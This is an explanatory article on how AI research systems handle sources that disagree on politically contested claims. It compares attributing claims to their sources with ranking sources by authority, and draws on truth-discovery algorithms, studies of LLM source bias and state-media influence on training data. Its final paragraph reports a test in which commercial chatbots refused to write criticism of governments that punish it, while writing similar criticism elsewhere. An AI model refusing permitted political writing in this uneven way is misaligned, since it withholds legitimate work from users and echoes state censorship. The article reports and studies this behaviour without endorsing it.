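# Politically contested claims in AI-generated research: attributing claims to their sources instead of ranking sources by authority

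## What happens when an AI research system finds sources that disagree

An AI research system is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes a cited answer or report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer elaborate versions under the name "deep research". Chatbots that run a quick web search before replying and the AI summaries at the top of search results are lighter versions. All of them retrieve documents that contradict each other. Often the cause is mundane, such as an old page that still carries last year's figure. On political subjects, sources tend to disagree because governments, parties, campaigners and newspapers write with different aims and from different places. The reader gets a quite different answer depending on whether the system repeats only the claim from the source it ranks highest or reports the rival claims and who makes each one.

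A small but growing share of people use these systems for news or politics. In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). A few weeks before the 2026 midterms, 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. In search results, 77% of adults come across AI summaries at least sometimes (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). All these figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.

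Some people ask chatbots to settle disputes, and that matters more here than how many people ask. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that 71% of those users had used a chatbot to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and that 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The group included only 427 people, so each figure could be off by nearly six points. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a third of the people who get news from chatbots, across 45 markets, said they ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking through to the original source, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through, so more than half of these users do not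 do so regularly.

### An invented march

In a hypothetical case, police report that 40,000 people attended a march, the organisers report 150,000, and a university team counting from aerial photographs estimates 65,000. Three newspapers repeat the police figure. The ministry calls the event a riot and the organisers call it a peaceful protest. They also disagree about whether police used tear gas before anyone threw stones, and whether the march's cause is just. Someone who wasn't there asks an AI research system what happened.

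### From question to report

The older and simpler design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model draws on documents fetched for the question as well as its training. A plain RAG system searches a fixed collection and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input before the model writes. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes the newer systems as a loop of planning, gathering, remembering and writing, in which what the system has read can change what it looks for next.

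*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the loop to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a short list of titles, addresses and excerpts, and a fetch returns the full text of one page. The system searches and fetches until it stops, then writes a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *q* is the question, *D* is the pool of documents it has collected, and *f* is the trained model. Apart from what the model retains from training, *D* is the report's only source of information about the world. The paper grades a report on how well *D* supports it, on its consistency across the documents in *D*, and on how completely it answers *q*. A report on the march that drew only on police and ministry documents could score very well on support and consistency.

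A system given the question about the march would start by breaking it into smaller ones, such as how many people came and whether there was violence. Shi and colleagues distinguish systems that write all their sub-questions at once from systems that write each one after seeing the answer to the last. This matters for disputes because a system that plans only once can't respond to a police estimate of 40,000 by adding a question about who disputes it. Some products let the user intervene. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the plan before the research starts and name websites that should get more weight than the rest of the web.

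The next step is retrieval, which discards most of the sources found. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for academic research groups, reports that a search typically finds roughly 100 candidates, of which the system selects 25 to 30 to read in full. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's engineers recalled that their early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that churn out pages designed to rank well in search results, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding rules about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. So a judgement about which sources deserve attention is made before the system has seen any disagreement.

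The system then reads the sources and turns them into notes. If a note says "attendance: 40,000" instead of "police: 40,000", it loses the source of the figure, and no later stage can restore it without going back to the page. Many systems also keep a working memory, and Shi and colleagues describe memory tools that resolve contradictions as they arise. Mem0 can delete a stored fact that has become outdated or that contradicts another, while Zep keeps the older fact but marks it as superseded from a certain time. That is sensible when a company changes its chief executive. In the case of the march, it could mark the police count as out of date because the university published its own a few days later, although the police still stand by their number.

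The last steps are synthesis and citation, in which the system outlines the report, drafts it, and links sentences to pages. In Anthropic's research system, which Shi and colleagues take as their main example, a lead agent divides the work among helpers, using one or two for a simple lookup and ten or more for a question with many sides. The helpers log where they found each piece of information, and the lead agent uses the log to add the links. These links are weaker than attribution, which means naming in the text the source that makes a claim. If a report says "Some 40,000 people marched" and links to a newspaper, the sentence has a citation but doesn't tell the reader that the number came from the police.

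### Claims, sources and conflicts

A claim is a single statement, considered separately from the document it appears in. A source is whoever or whatever makes the claim or passes it on, such as a ministry, a witness or a newspaper article. This distinction affects how many estimates of the march's size the system counts. Suppose it fetches the police statement, the organisers' statement, the university's study and the three newspaper stories. Four of the six documents give a figure of 40,000, but the newspapers did not count the crowd themselves, so there are only three estimates.

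*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a working definition of substantive conflict, written as instructions for a model that grades other systems' answers. Sources conflict when they contradict each other on a core fact, when important numbers or dates differ significantly, or when they take clearly opposing stances. They do not conflict merely because one is more detailed, words the same fact differently, or adds something compatible. For example, a newspaper that wrote "tens of thousands" would not be contradicting a more precise police figure in that range.

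Some sources only appear to disagree. If the police had counted the people present at four o'clock and the organisers had counted everyone who joined during the day, both could be right, and it would be useful to report that they counted different things. Many conflicts remain even when the question is clear. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of research on contradictory text, cites a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

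A politically contested claim is one on which sources divide along political, national or ideological lines. The question can be easy or hard, and its answer may still be knowable. Counting people is hardly a political task, but the size of the march is politically contested because the state gives one number and its opponents give another nearly four times as large.

### Four kinds of dispute

The crowd had a definite size, even if nobody knows it and even though both parties may have reasons to overstate or understate it. A better method gives an estimate closer to the actual number.

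The question of whether the tear gas or the stones came first also has a true answer. But almost every witness was partisan, either a marcher or an officer, and the event can't be repeated. If no camera recorded it, the evidence may never amount to more than the witnesses' accounts.

The disagreement over "riot" and "peaceful protest" is different because the parties are applying a loaded category. The ministry and the organisers could agree about every stone and every canister and still disagree about the word, because they may differ on how much violence, by how many of those present, makes a riot. Calling the event a riot also suggests that dispersing the crowd was right. Where a statute defines riot, a system can compare the event with the statute, but this answers a narrower question than the one the two sides are disputing.

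Whether the marchers' cause is just is a value judgement. Facts are relevant to it, such as what they want changed and who would pay for the change, but people who agree on all the facts can continue to weigh them differently.

Liu and Roth divide conflicts into those of fact and those of opinion. The size of a crowd is a matter of fact and the justice of its cause is a matter of opinion, but calling the event a "riot" involves both. A single sentence can also combine several claims. "Police dispersed a riot of 40,000 people who had attacked them unprovoked" contains a quantity, a category and a claim about the order of events, and a system that records it as one fact repeats the ministry's account of all three. This is the practical reason for working with individual claims rather than documents or even sentences.

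### Four responses to a conflict

A system may merge its sources into one conclusion without acknowledging that they conflict, which the grading instructions quoted above call "source blending." The crudest way to do this is to average the sources' figures. The mean of the three counts of the march, for example, is 85,000, a figure that nobody reported and no evidence supports. *MuninAI* explicitly requires the written synthesis to report a disagreement instead of averaging it away.

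A system that notices the conflict can accept the claim of the source it ranks most trustworthy, which is called authority-based resolution. Its report would put the march at 40,000 people if it ranked official bodies first, and at 65,000 if it ranked academic work first. Shi and colleagues describe a version in which the system gives a leading scientific journal a higher score than an unverified blog and weighs their statements accordingly. They also list a panel of AI agents that debates the documents, and training that rewards statements the documents strongly and consistently support. As they describe them, all three strategies are meant to produce a single answer. The training method is particularly weak in a case like the march, because three newspapers repeating one police statement can look like consistent support.

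The system can instead attribute each claim to its source, reporting that police put the crowd at 40,000, the organisers at 150,000, and a university team using aerial photographs at 65,000. This report is accurate whichever count is right, but it leaves the reader with a range of 110,000 people and no help in narrowing it. The practice is called perspective annotation when the system also records each party's affiliation, interest and evidence.

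Adjudication means examining the evidence for rival claims and stating which is right. For a crowd, a rough check is to multiply area by density. Suppose the photographs show that the marchers filled 30,000 square metres at the busiest moment. The organisers' figure would then require five people per square metre, packed so tightly that they could hardly walk. The university's figure would require a little over two people per square metre, and the police's 1.3. The photographs can show which density looks right. The result still needs a caveat about people who came early and left, but it gives readers a reason to prefer one number and a calculation they can repeat.

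The system can instead withhold an answer. Liu and Roth describe systems with an added component trained to estimate when an answer is likely to be wrong. The systems abstain in those cases. On the tear gas, a system might say that the available evidence does not establish which came first, and still report what each side alleges.

Adjudication and deference to rank are easy to confuse because both can produce the same unqualified statement. A system defers if it reports 65,000 because universities outrank police forces, and adjudicates if it reports 65,000 because the photographs cover the whole route and others can repeat the count. If the police had produced the photographic count and the university an unexplained 40,000, the deferring system would switch to 40,000, while the adjudicating system would still report 65,000. The distinction probably can't be perfectly sharp, because a source's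 record and its access to the scene are also evidence.

 What separates the two is whether the system ever looks past the name to the evidence.

When sources disagree, current AI research systems often do not check the underlying evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same and added one plausible document that stated a conflicting answer outright. The agents then did not consistently fetch the underlying records, reconcile them and act on them. The benchmark covers knowledge work such as financial analysis, not politics, but the march offers a similar shortcut, because a headline states the figure of 40,000 outright, while someone has to count the people in the photographs.

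Ranking is also convenient because, unlike adjudication, it always produces an answer. No photograph can show whether the cause was just, and perhaps none shows who started the violence. A system that ranks the ministry above the organisers can still produce an answer to both questions, and to whether the event was a riot, as easily as it produces a crowd figure.

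## How systems pick a winner by ranking sources

A system that defers to the highest-ranked source needs a way to rank sources, and computer scientists were building such rankings automatically years before chatbots, in a field called truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the field as combining conflicting information from many sources by estimating how reliable each source is. The problem is circular, because a program judges sources by whether their claims are true but needs to know which sources are reliable to tell which claims are true.

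### Trust computed from agreement

TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2008, starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Every source has a trust score between 0 and 1, and every claim has a confidence score on the same scale. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison of such programs, sets out the two rules that connect them. A source's trust is the mean confidence of its claims. A claim's confidence is one minus the probability that all of its sources are wrong:

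*C*(*v*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *T*(*s*))

In this formula, *v* is the claim, *T*(*s*) is the trust of source *s*, and the product runs over every source that makes the claim. The program computes confidence from trust, then trust from confidence, and repeats until the trust scores barely change between rounds.

Suppose the three newspapers that printed the police count of the march each have a trust score of 0.8, and the university has 0.9. The confidence in the police figure of 40,000 is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992. The university is the only source for 65,000, so that figure has a confidence of 0.9 and the system picks 40,000. But all three newspapers copied the police, and multiplying their chances of error is valid only if their errors are independent. If these were the only claims on record, the next round would compound the error by raising each newspaper's trust to 0.992 while the university's stayed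 at 0.9, and the confidence in 40,000 would pass 0.999999.

TruthFinder also lets similar claims support each other, so an estimate of 60,000 would add some support to the university's figure of 65,000. According to *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, this makes the program sensitive to the number of different values it compares, which helps explain why it does relatively badly when there are many conflicts.

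### When sources copy each other

TruthFinder partly corrects for copying with a "dampening factor" that shrinks every claim's score in case its sources are not independent. On the program's logarithmic scale, where the contributions of different sources add up, the three newspapers score 4.83 and the university 2.30. A dampening factor of 0.3 reduces these scores to 1.45 and 0.69. The police figure still wins because the program applies the same factor to copied and independent claims.

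*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed detecting the copiers instead, by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the truth but rarely on the same error. If two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and each question has 100 possible wrong answers, then working independently they give the same wrong answer to 0.04% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the share is 16%, or 400 times as high. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence, since copying raises their share only from 64% to 77%.

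The program then discounts the copiers' votes. If a source copies with probability *p*, and copies a share *c* of its data when it does, its vote counts as 1 − *cp* instead of 1. The program must estimate copying and truth together, because it can't identify a shared mistake without an estimate of the right answer.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of the books, TruthFinder for 83%, and their method for 87%, or 89% when it also allowed for similar answers. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58%, so in this data being widely copied was a poor sign of reliability.

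The method would not necessarily help with the march. It needs a long record of answers to compare, and if it has already accepted 40,000 as true, it treats the newspapers' agreement as the weak kind of evidence. It also compares only the values that sources give. If a newspaper prints "according to police" beside the figure, a language model can use those words to identify the figure's source, but this method ignores them.

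Simulated attacks exposed another weakness: the program is good at stopping habitual liars but can be fooled by a source that is right about nearly everything and lies once. Against 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not overturn a single true value. But four falsifiers could overturn one if they copied only 80% of the data of a falsifier that was accurate about everything else. Overturning five values this way took more than 700 falsifiers.

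Checking for copies can also make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* by Li, Dong and colleagues.

### Scoring the web by its facts

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried the idea on a much larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used software to extract 2.8 billion statements from the web, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". A page's score is the estimated probability that a value it gives is correct. Like TruthFinder, the program alternates between estimating the accuracy of pages and the truth of their statements.

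The extraction software made far more errors than the pages did. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings for each answer. The researchers therefore estimated separately whether a page makes a statement and whether the statement is true. Otherwise, pages would be ranked lower because of the software's mistakes. An AI research system has the same problem if it misreads a source and then marks it as unreliable.

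The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The scores had almost no relationship to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. In a manual check of 100 sites with high accuracy scores, the researchers judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5. This is a good argument for ranking by accuracy instead of popularity, at least where accuracy can be measured.

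The program assumes that each question has a single true value, which suits a date of birth but not a political dispute over whether an event was a riot. It also counted trivial statements. A film website, for example, might earn a high score by repeating that Hindi films are in Hindi. Of the 100 sites in the manual check, 12 did not offer enough statements of substance. The program also did not detect when sources copied each other, which the researchers called an open problem at the scale of billions of sources.

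### Ranking inside a RAG system

A language model can judge sources from their text as well as their track record. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves five documents, compares them in pairs and sorts the conflicts into three types. When documents disagree because they come from different periods, it favours the latest. When they differ in opinion, it presents each view and names its source. It ranks sources by credibility only for factual conflicts.

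To rank the documents, a language model gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. The system then gives more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between documents, which it measures using entropy. A criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − *E*, where *E* is the entropy of its scores, scaled to equal 1 when every document has the same score. If the police, the organisers and the university all score 0.9 for recency but 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for authority, recency gets no weight and authority gets some.

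The system then defines an ideal document with the best score on every criterion and an opposite with the worst. It ranks each real document by its closeness to the ideal, *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻), where *D*⁺ is its distance from the ideal and *D*⁻ is its distance from the opposite. Scores range from 0 for a document that matches the opposite to 1 for one that matches the ideal.

Authority received the largest weight, 0.312, followed by recency at 0.245. These weights are based on entropy, which measures only how much the scores differ between documents. Authority would get the same weight if the documents with low authority scores were the accurate ones, so its large weight is not evidence that authoritative sources are more often right.

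The evidence that the ranking works comes from a separate test on 200 factual conflicts for which people had identified the right source. The system chose correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for asking the language model to choose a source, 71.2% for equal weights and 53.4% for random choice. The formula therefore improves on asking the language model directly by a little over four points, but it still picks the wrong source in about one case in six.

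The system as a whole also correctly answered 68.9% of the questions in a set called ConflictQA, compared with 63.1% for the best alternative and 49.2% for a standard RAG system. Another language model graded the answers and appeared slightly biased towards Wang and colleagues' format, but the researchers estimate that at least three percentage points of the lead would remain without this bias.

For political questions, the sorting step may matter more than the ranking. The classifier correctly categorised 74.3% of document pairs on the researchers' own test set and 65.7% on a set of naturally ambiguous questions. It was worst at recognising conflicts of opinion. If it classified the dispute over "riot" as factual, the system would rank the ministry against the organisers and might favour the ministry because of its authority. If it classified the size of the crowd as a matter of opinion,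 the system would present all the counts without trying to determine which was right.

### Rankings that nobody wrote down

A language model can favour some sources even if its developers never gave it a ranking. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about fictional people, buildings, events and other things. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were also fictional, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge of the sources or the subjects.

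Each model had to choose between the two answers, first with no sources named and then with a source attached to each record. The researchers measured its preference as the change in the probability of an answer:

preference = *P*(answer A, with sources) − *P*(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when no sources are named, and 70% when A is attributed to a civil registry and answer B to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favoured either the first or the second record.

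The models largely agreed in ranking government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a record with any named source over one marked as having no source.

Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and social media accounts with many followers. To check whether the models were just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the effect disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference. When the researchers asked the models which source was more credible, the answers usually matched the models' behaviour but contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons, so developers can't rely on asking a model how it ranks sources.

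Nothing in the records showed which answer was right, so the best response was to decline to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability, whether or not the records had sources. A few gave it much more, including one Qwen model that gave it 59.4% without sources but 45.8% with them, although knowing who made each claim did not show which was true.

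Repetition could overturn the hierarchy. When two social media users gave one answer in separate records and a government source gave another, all the models chose the social media users' answer. The average preference shifted by 33.9 points compared with a test that had one record on each side. It shifted by almost as much, 30.0 points, when both social media records came from the same user. But when the researchers put both users' names on a single record, the models still chose the government's answer, and the shift was only 6.2 points. The effect came mostly from the text appearing twice, and the number of people behind it mattered much less.

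For the march, both tendencies would favour the police figure, because it is official and repeated. Merging the copies into one record that lists every outlet might remove much of the advantage from repetition. The researchers warn that duplicates are harder to find in real documents than in their identical tables, and that a system should keep track of the sources when it merges duplicates.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original hierarchy. Schuster and colleagues then retrained the smallest Gemma model so that its answers to pairs with a repeated record would match the original model's answers to the same pairs without repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a record from a government source conflicted with one that had no source, while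 keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the government. The retraining used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source absent from the training data.

The fix makes a model's ranking more stable without making it correct. The researchers say that no single order of sources is correct in every context, and that institutions can be captured by private interests. Their experiments used short factual questions in English and did not let the models reason step by step, so newer systems that read whole articles and reason at length may behave differently.

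### Rankings that people make

Since 2018, Wikipedia's editors have kept a public list of frequently discussed sources, known as the perennial sources list. They sort sources into categories such as generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable and deprecated, the last of which editors should normally not cite. They decide the ratings in public discussions, which they archive. A good rating does not cover everything a source publishes, and editors may still cite a poorly rated source in some cases, such as a deprecated newspaper for uncontroversial facts about itself.

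Many ratings cover only some subjects or periods. In June 2024, Wikipedia's editors rated Fox News generally unreliable for politics and science, but not for other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET differently for three periods, because its standards fell after a change of owner and again after it began publishing AI-generated articles. An AI system that gave each website a single score would lose these distinctions. The ratings also depend on who votes. Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own decisions, and the Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, which the English edition largely rejects.

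The company NewsGuard pays journalists to rate news sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine criteria, each worth a different number of points, that add up to a score out of 100. They include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. NewsGuard publishes an explanation with each score. It used to mark scores of 60 or more green and lower scores red, but its *Note to Users* announced that it would show the exact score instead. Researchers still use the old cutoff. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for example, classifies every site below 60 as unreliable.

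These scores can also reach AI systems. In *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard lists AI providers among its customers and says it covers more than 35,000 sources. But a list of news publishers would be of limited use for the march, because it would probably have scores for the three newspapers and none for the police, the organisers or the university team.

### The case for ranking

Source rankings would be hard to defend if they reflected only their makers' tastes. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's, that use different criteria and scales. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then combined the ratings, leaving out NewsGuard's for licensing reasons, into one score for each of 11,520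 websites. A single underlying dimension accounted for 68% of the variation. This is what one would expect if the raters were detecting real differences in journalistic standards. It is not proof, because the combined scores would still contain any bias that all the raters share, and the researchers had to estimate many missing ratings.

Ranking sources also takes less work than checking each claim. Lin and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post online, while one rating covers everything a site publishes. They accept that ratings are less precise, since good newspapers sometimes publish slanted articles and poor sites often reprint reliable agency reports. A research system can't read every page it finds, and a site's record is a better guide to what to read than its position in the search results.

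The best argument for ranking may be that it protects against fabricated sources. Anyone can now generate a convincing local newspaper in an afternoon, complete with an invented eyewitness count of the march. A system that reports every claim with its source would include that newspaper in its answer, while one that requires sources to have an established record would leave it out.

The result depends heavily on how the ranking enters the calculation. With TruthFinder's formula, 22 fake newspapers with a trust of only 0.1 each would reach a combined confidence of 0.902, narrowly beating the university's 0.9. A minimum score for inclusion avoids this because excluded sites add nothing, however many there are. But it also excludes honest sources that nobody has rated yet.

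Someone still has to choose the minimum score, and the rating sets do not share a scale. Lin and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites in one set but only 29% in another, partly because the sets cover different sites. The raters also disagree much more about some sites than others. The New York Times scored at least 0.81 out of 1 in all six sets, while Common Dreams, a progressive news site, scored 0.75 in one and 0.03 in another. Whether a system reads Common Dreams could therefore depend on which set its developers chose.

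## Why ranking sources fails on politically contested claims

Better ratings could keep a fabricated newspaper out of a report on the march, but they would not settle the dispute between the police and the organisers over the count. A rating measures how careful a source usually is, but the police have a stake in the answer, and many readers may not accept them as a judge of it.

### When the authority is a party to the dispute

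The police probably know more about the march than anyone else, because they had officers along the whole route and kept radio logs. But they also fired the tear gas, and a low count suits the ministry they answer to. Whoever is responsible for an event usually holds the records of it, so a ranking that places official sources higher because of their access will tend to favour an interested party.

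*DeepSeek for healthcare*, a paper on the medical use of a Chinese language model, reports that in the first weeks of COVID-19, officials in China said they had no clear sign that the virus spread from person to person, and stopped healthcare workers from sharing evidence that it did. International health organisations then amplified the official claim. An AI research system that ranked official bodies first and private individuals last would have put the government above the doctors treating the patients. It might also have counted the international organisations as confirmation.

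Interests can affect research as well. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay only for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a system that scores both kinds of study as "peer-reviewed research" discards useful information about who sponsored them.

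A defender of ranking can rightly reply that an interest does not make a claim false. The organisers have an interest too, and in many conflicts nobody without one was close enough to see anything, so a system can't simply drop interested sources. But a single score per source can't reflect how the same interest affects different claims. The police's interest would make them more credible if they admitted that an officer fired before anyone threw a stone, and less credible if they denied it.

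### When readers do not accept the same authorities

Americans of different parties disagree about whom to trust. For each party, the table gives the share that trusts the mass media at least a fair amount, the share that has at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and the share that trusts the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
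|---|---|---|
| Mass media, 2025 | 51% | 8% |
| Mass media, September 2026 | 50% | 22% |
| Scientists, published January 2026 | 90% | 65% |
| Federal government, May 2024 | 35% | 11% |
| Federal government, September 2025 | 9% | 26% |

The media figures are from Gallup polls, as reported in Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) and Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). The figures on scientists are from Kikuchi's *Americans' confidence in scientists* (2026), a Pew Research Center report. Pew also ran the surveys on government.

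Trust in the government reversed after the presidency changed hands in January 2025. In Gallup's polling, the share of Republicans who trust the media nearly tripled in a year. Gallup's report, *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026), attributes the overall rise mainly to Republicans. *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) found an increase in both parties. Newspapers can't have become that much more accurate in twelve months, so these trust ratings are a poor measure of reliability.

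A developer can't defend a ranking by claiming that everyone accepts it, but a reader's distrust of a source doesn't show that the source is wrong. If the only aim were accuracy, a system could ignore the polls. But a report also has to give its readers a reason to believe it, and citing a ministry doesn't give one to a reader who thinks the ministry lies.

Ranking fact-checkers above other sources doesn't solve the problem, because governments now run their own, as *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes. In Russia, the state-backed project War on Fakes uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that fit official narratives and dismiss opposing accounts as manipulation. The Russian state also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easy to confuse with that of the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body. In Iran, fact-checkers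 associated with the government cited AI-altered photographs of protests as evidence that the protests were staged. The photographs may have been altered, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A system that looks up the fact-checkers' verdict gets both the finding about the photographs and the unsupported conclusion about the protests.

Asmolov expects national AI models to deepen the split, because governments want "epistemic sovereignty", the authority to define and legitimise knowledge within their own political community. There is less evidence for this forecast than for the rival networks. The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not proof that such a system fully works.

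The networks are still not equally good. The professional one has shared methods and standards, and a reader can often check whether a verdict follows from the evidence cited. Asmolov also insists that competing interpretations do not make all claims equally valid. But anyone can adopt the label "fact-checker", so a system has to look at how a particular organisation reached a particular verdict.

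### When official positions change

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would be near the top of almost any ranking of sources on vaccines. For years it stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 the agency rewrote the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a note that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change.

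No large new study had found a link in the meantime. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, had found no higher risk of autism among children given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The new page's argument could also be used against almost any reassurance, because no study can rule out every possible effect. Yet a system that deferred to the CDC would have changed its answer overnight, because the agency's name, web address and presumably its score had not changed. Giving the new page and the research equal room would have created false balance, which is not much better.

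Official views on the origin of COVID-19 have also changed, though less clearly. In August 2021, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and other agencies, including the CIA, were undecided. The Energy Department began to favour the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence.

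The CIA made its announcement two days after the Senate confirmed a new director who had long favoured the laboratory explanation, so the timing looks political. But the agency had begun its review under the previous director, and the Energy Department changed its view while Joe Biden was still president. A system that ranked the CIA first and reported that the virus came from a laboratory would omit the disagreement between agencies and, worse, the words "low confidence".

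Institutions should change their positions when the evidence changes, and one that never did would deserve less trust. But a ranking by name gives a revised position the same authority whether the revision follows new evidence or an election. Checking the institution's stated reason would help distinguish the two cases, as would checking bodies that answer to other governments. In December 2025, for example, the World Health Organization reaffirmed that the evidence shows no causal link between vaccines and autism.

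### When volume passes for authority

Repetition can overturn a language model's preference for official sources, and a government that controls the press can repeat its claims more than most organisations can. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this repeated text ends up in training data. They gathered 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and distributes approved content. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

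About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied the wording. A developer who filtered out state media by web address would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

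To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, a small open-weight model whose training data had included relatively little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese pages from CulturaX. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which shows that the scripted news had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

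The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared answers across languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question asked in Chinese and one to the same question asked in English. The assistants saw both answers in the same language and without labels. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

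The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that each contain over 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English. This is only a correlation, and outsiders can't test the cause directly because companies keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six together. They also repeated the comparisons with newer models at the time of publication.

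This influence reaches an AI research system before it fetches any pages, so ranking the pages can't remove it. The pages also have a similar problem. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* (Schlessinger et al., 2025) estimated that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, the earlier use caused the later one in an average of 24.2% of cases. The figure was 24.7% for the radio station Echo of Moscow, the paper's example of an independent outlet influenced by state media. A system that counted the station as separate confirmation would sometimes be counting state media twice.

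Governments' restrictions may also affect what models will write. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models with seven requests for political criticism, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The requests, made in English by a user in Australia, included asking for critical pamphlets and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the UK than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude, for instance, would write a pamphlet against King Charles but not against the king of Thailand.

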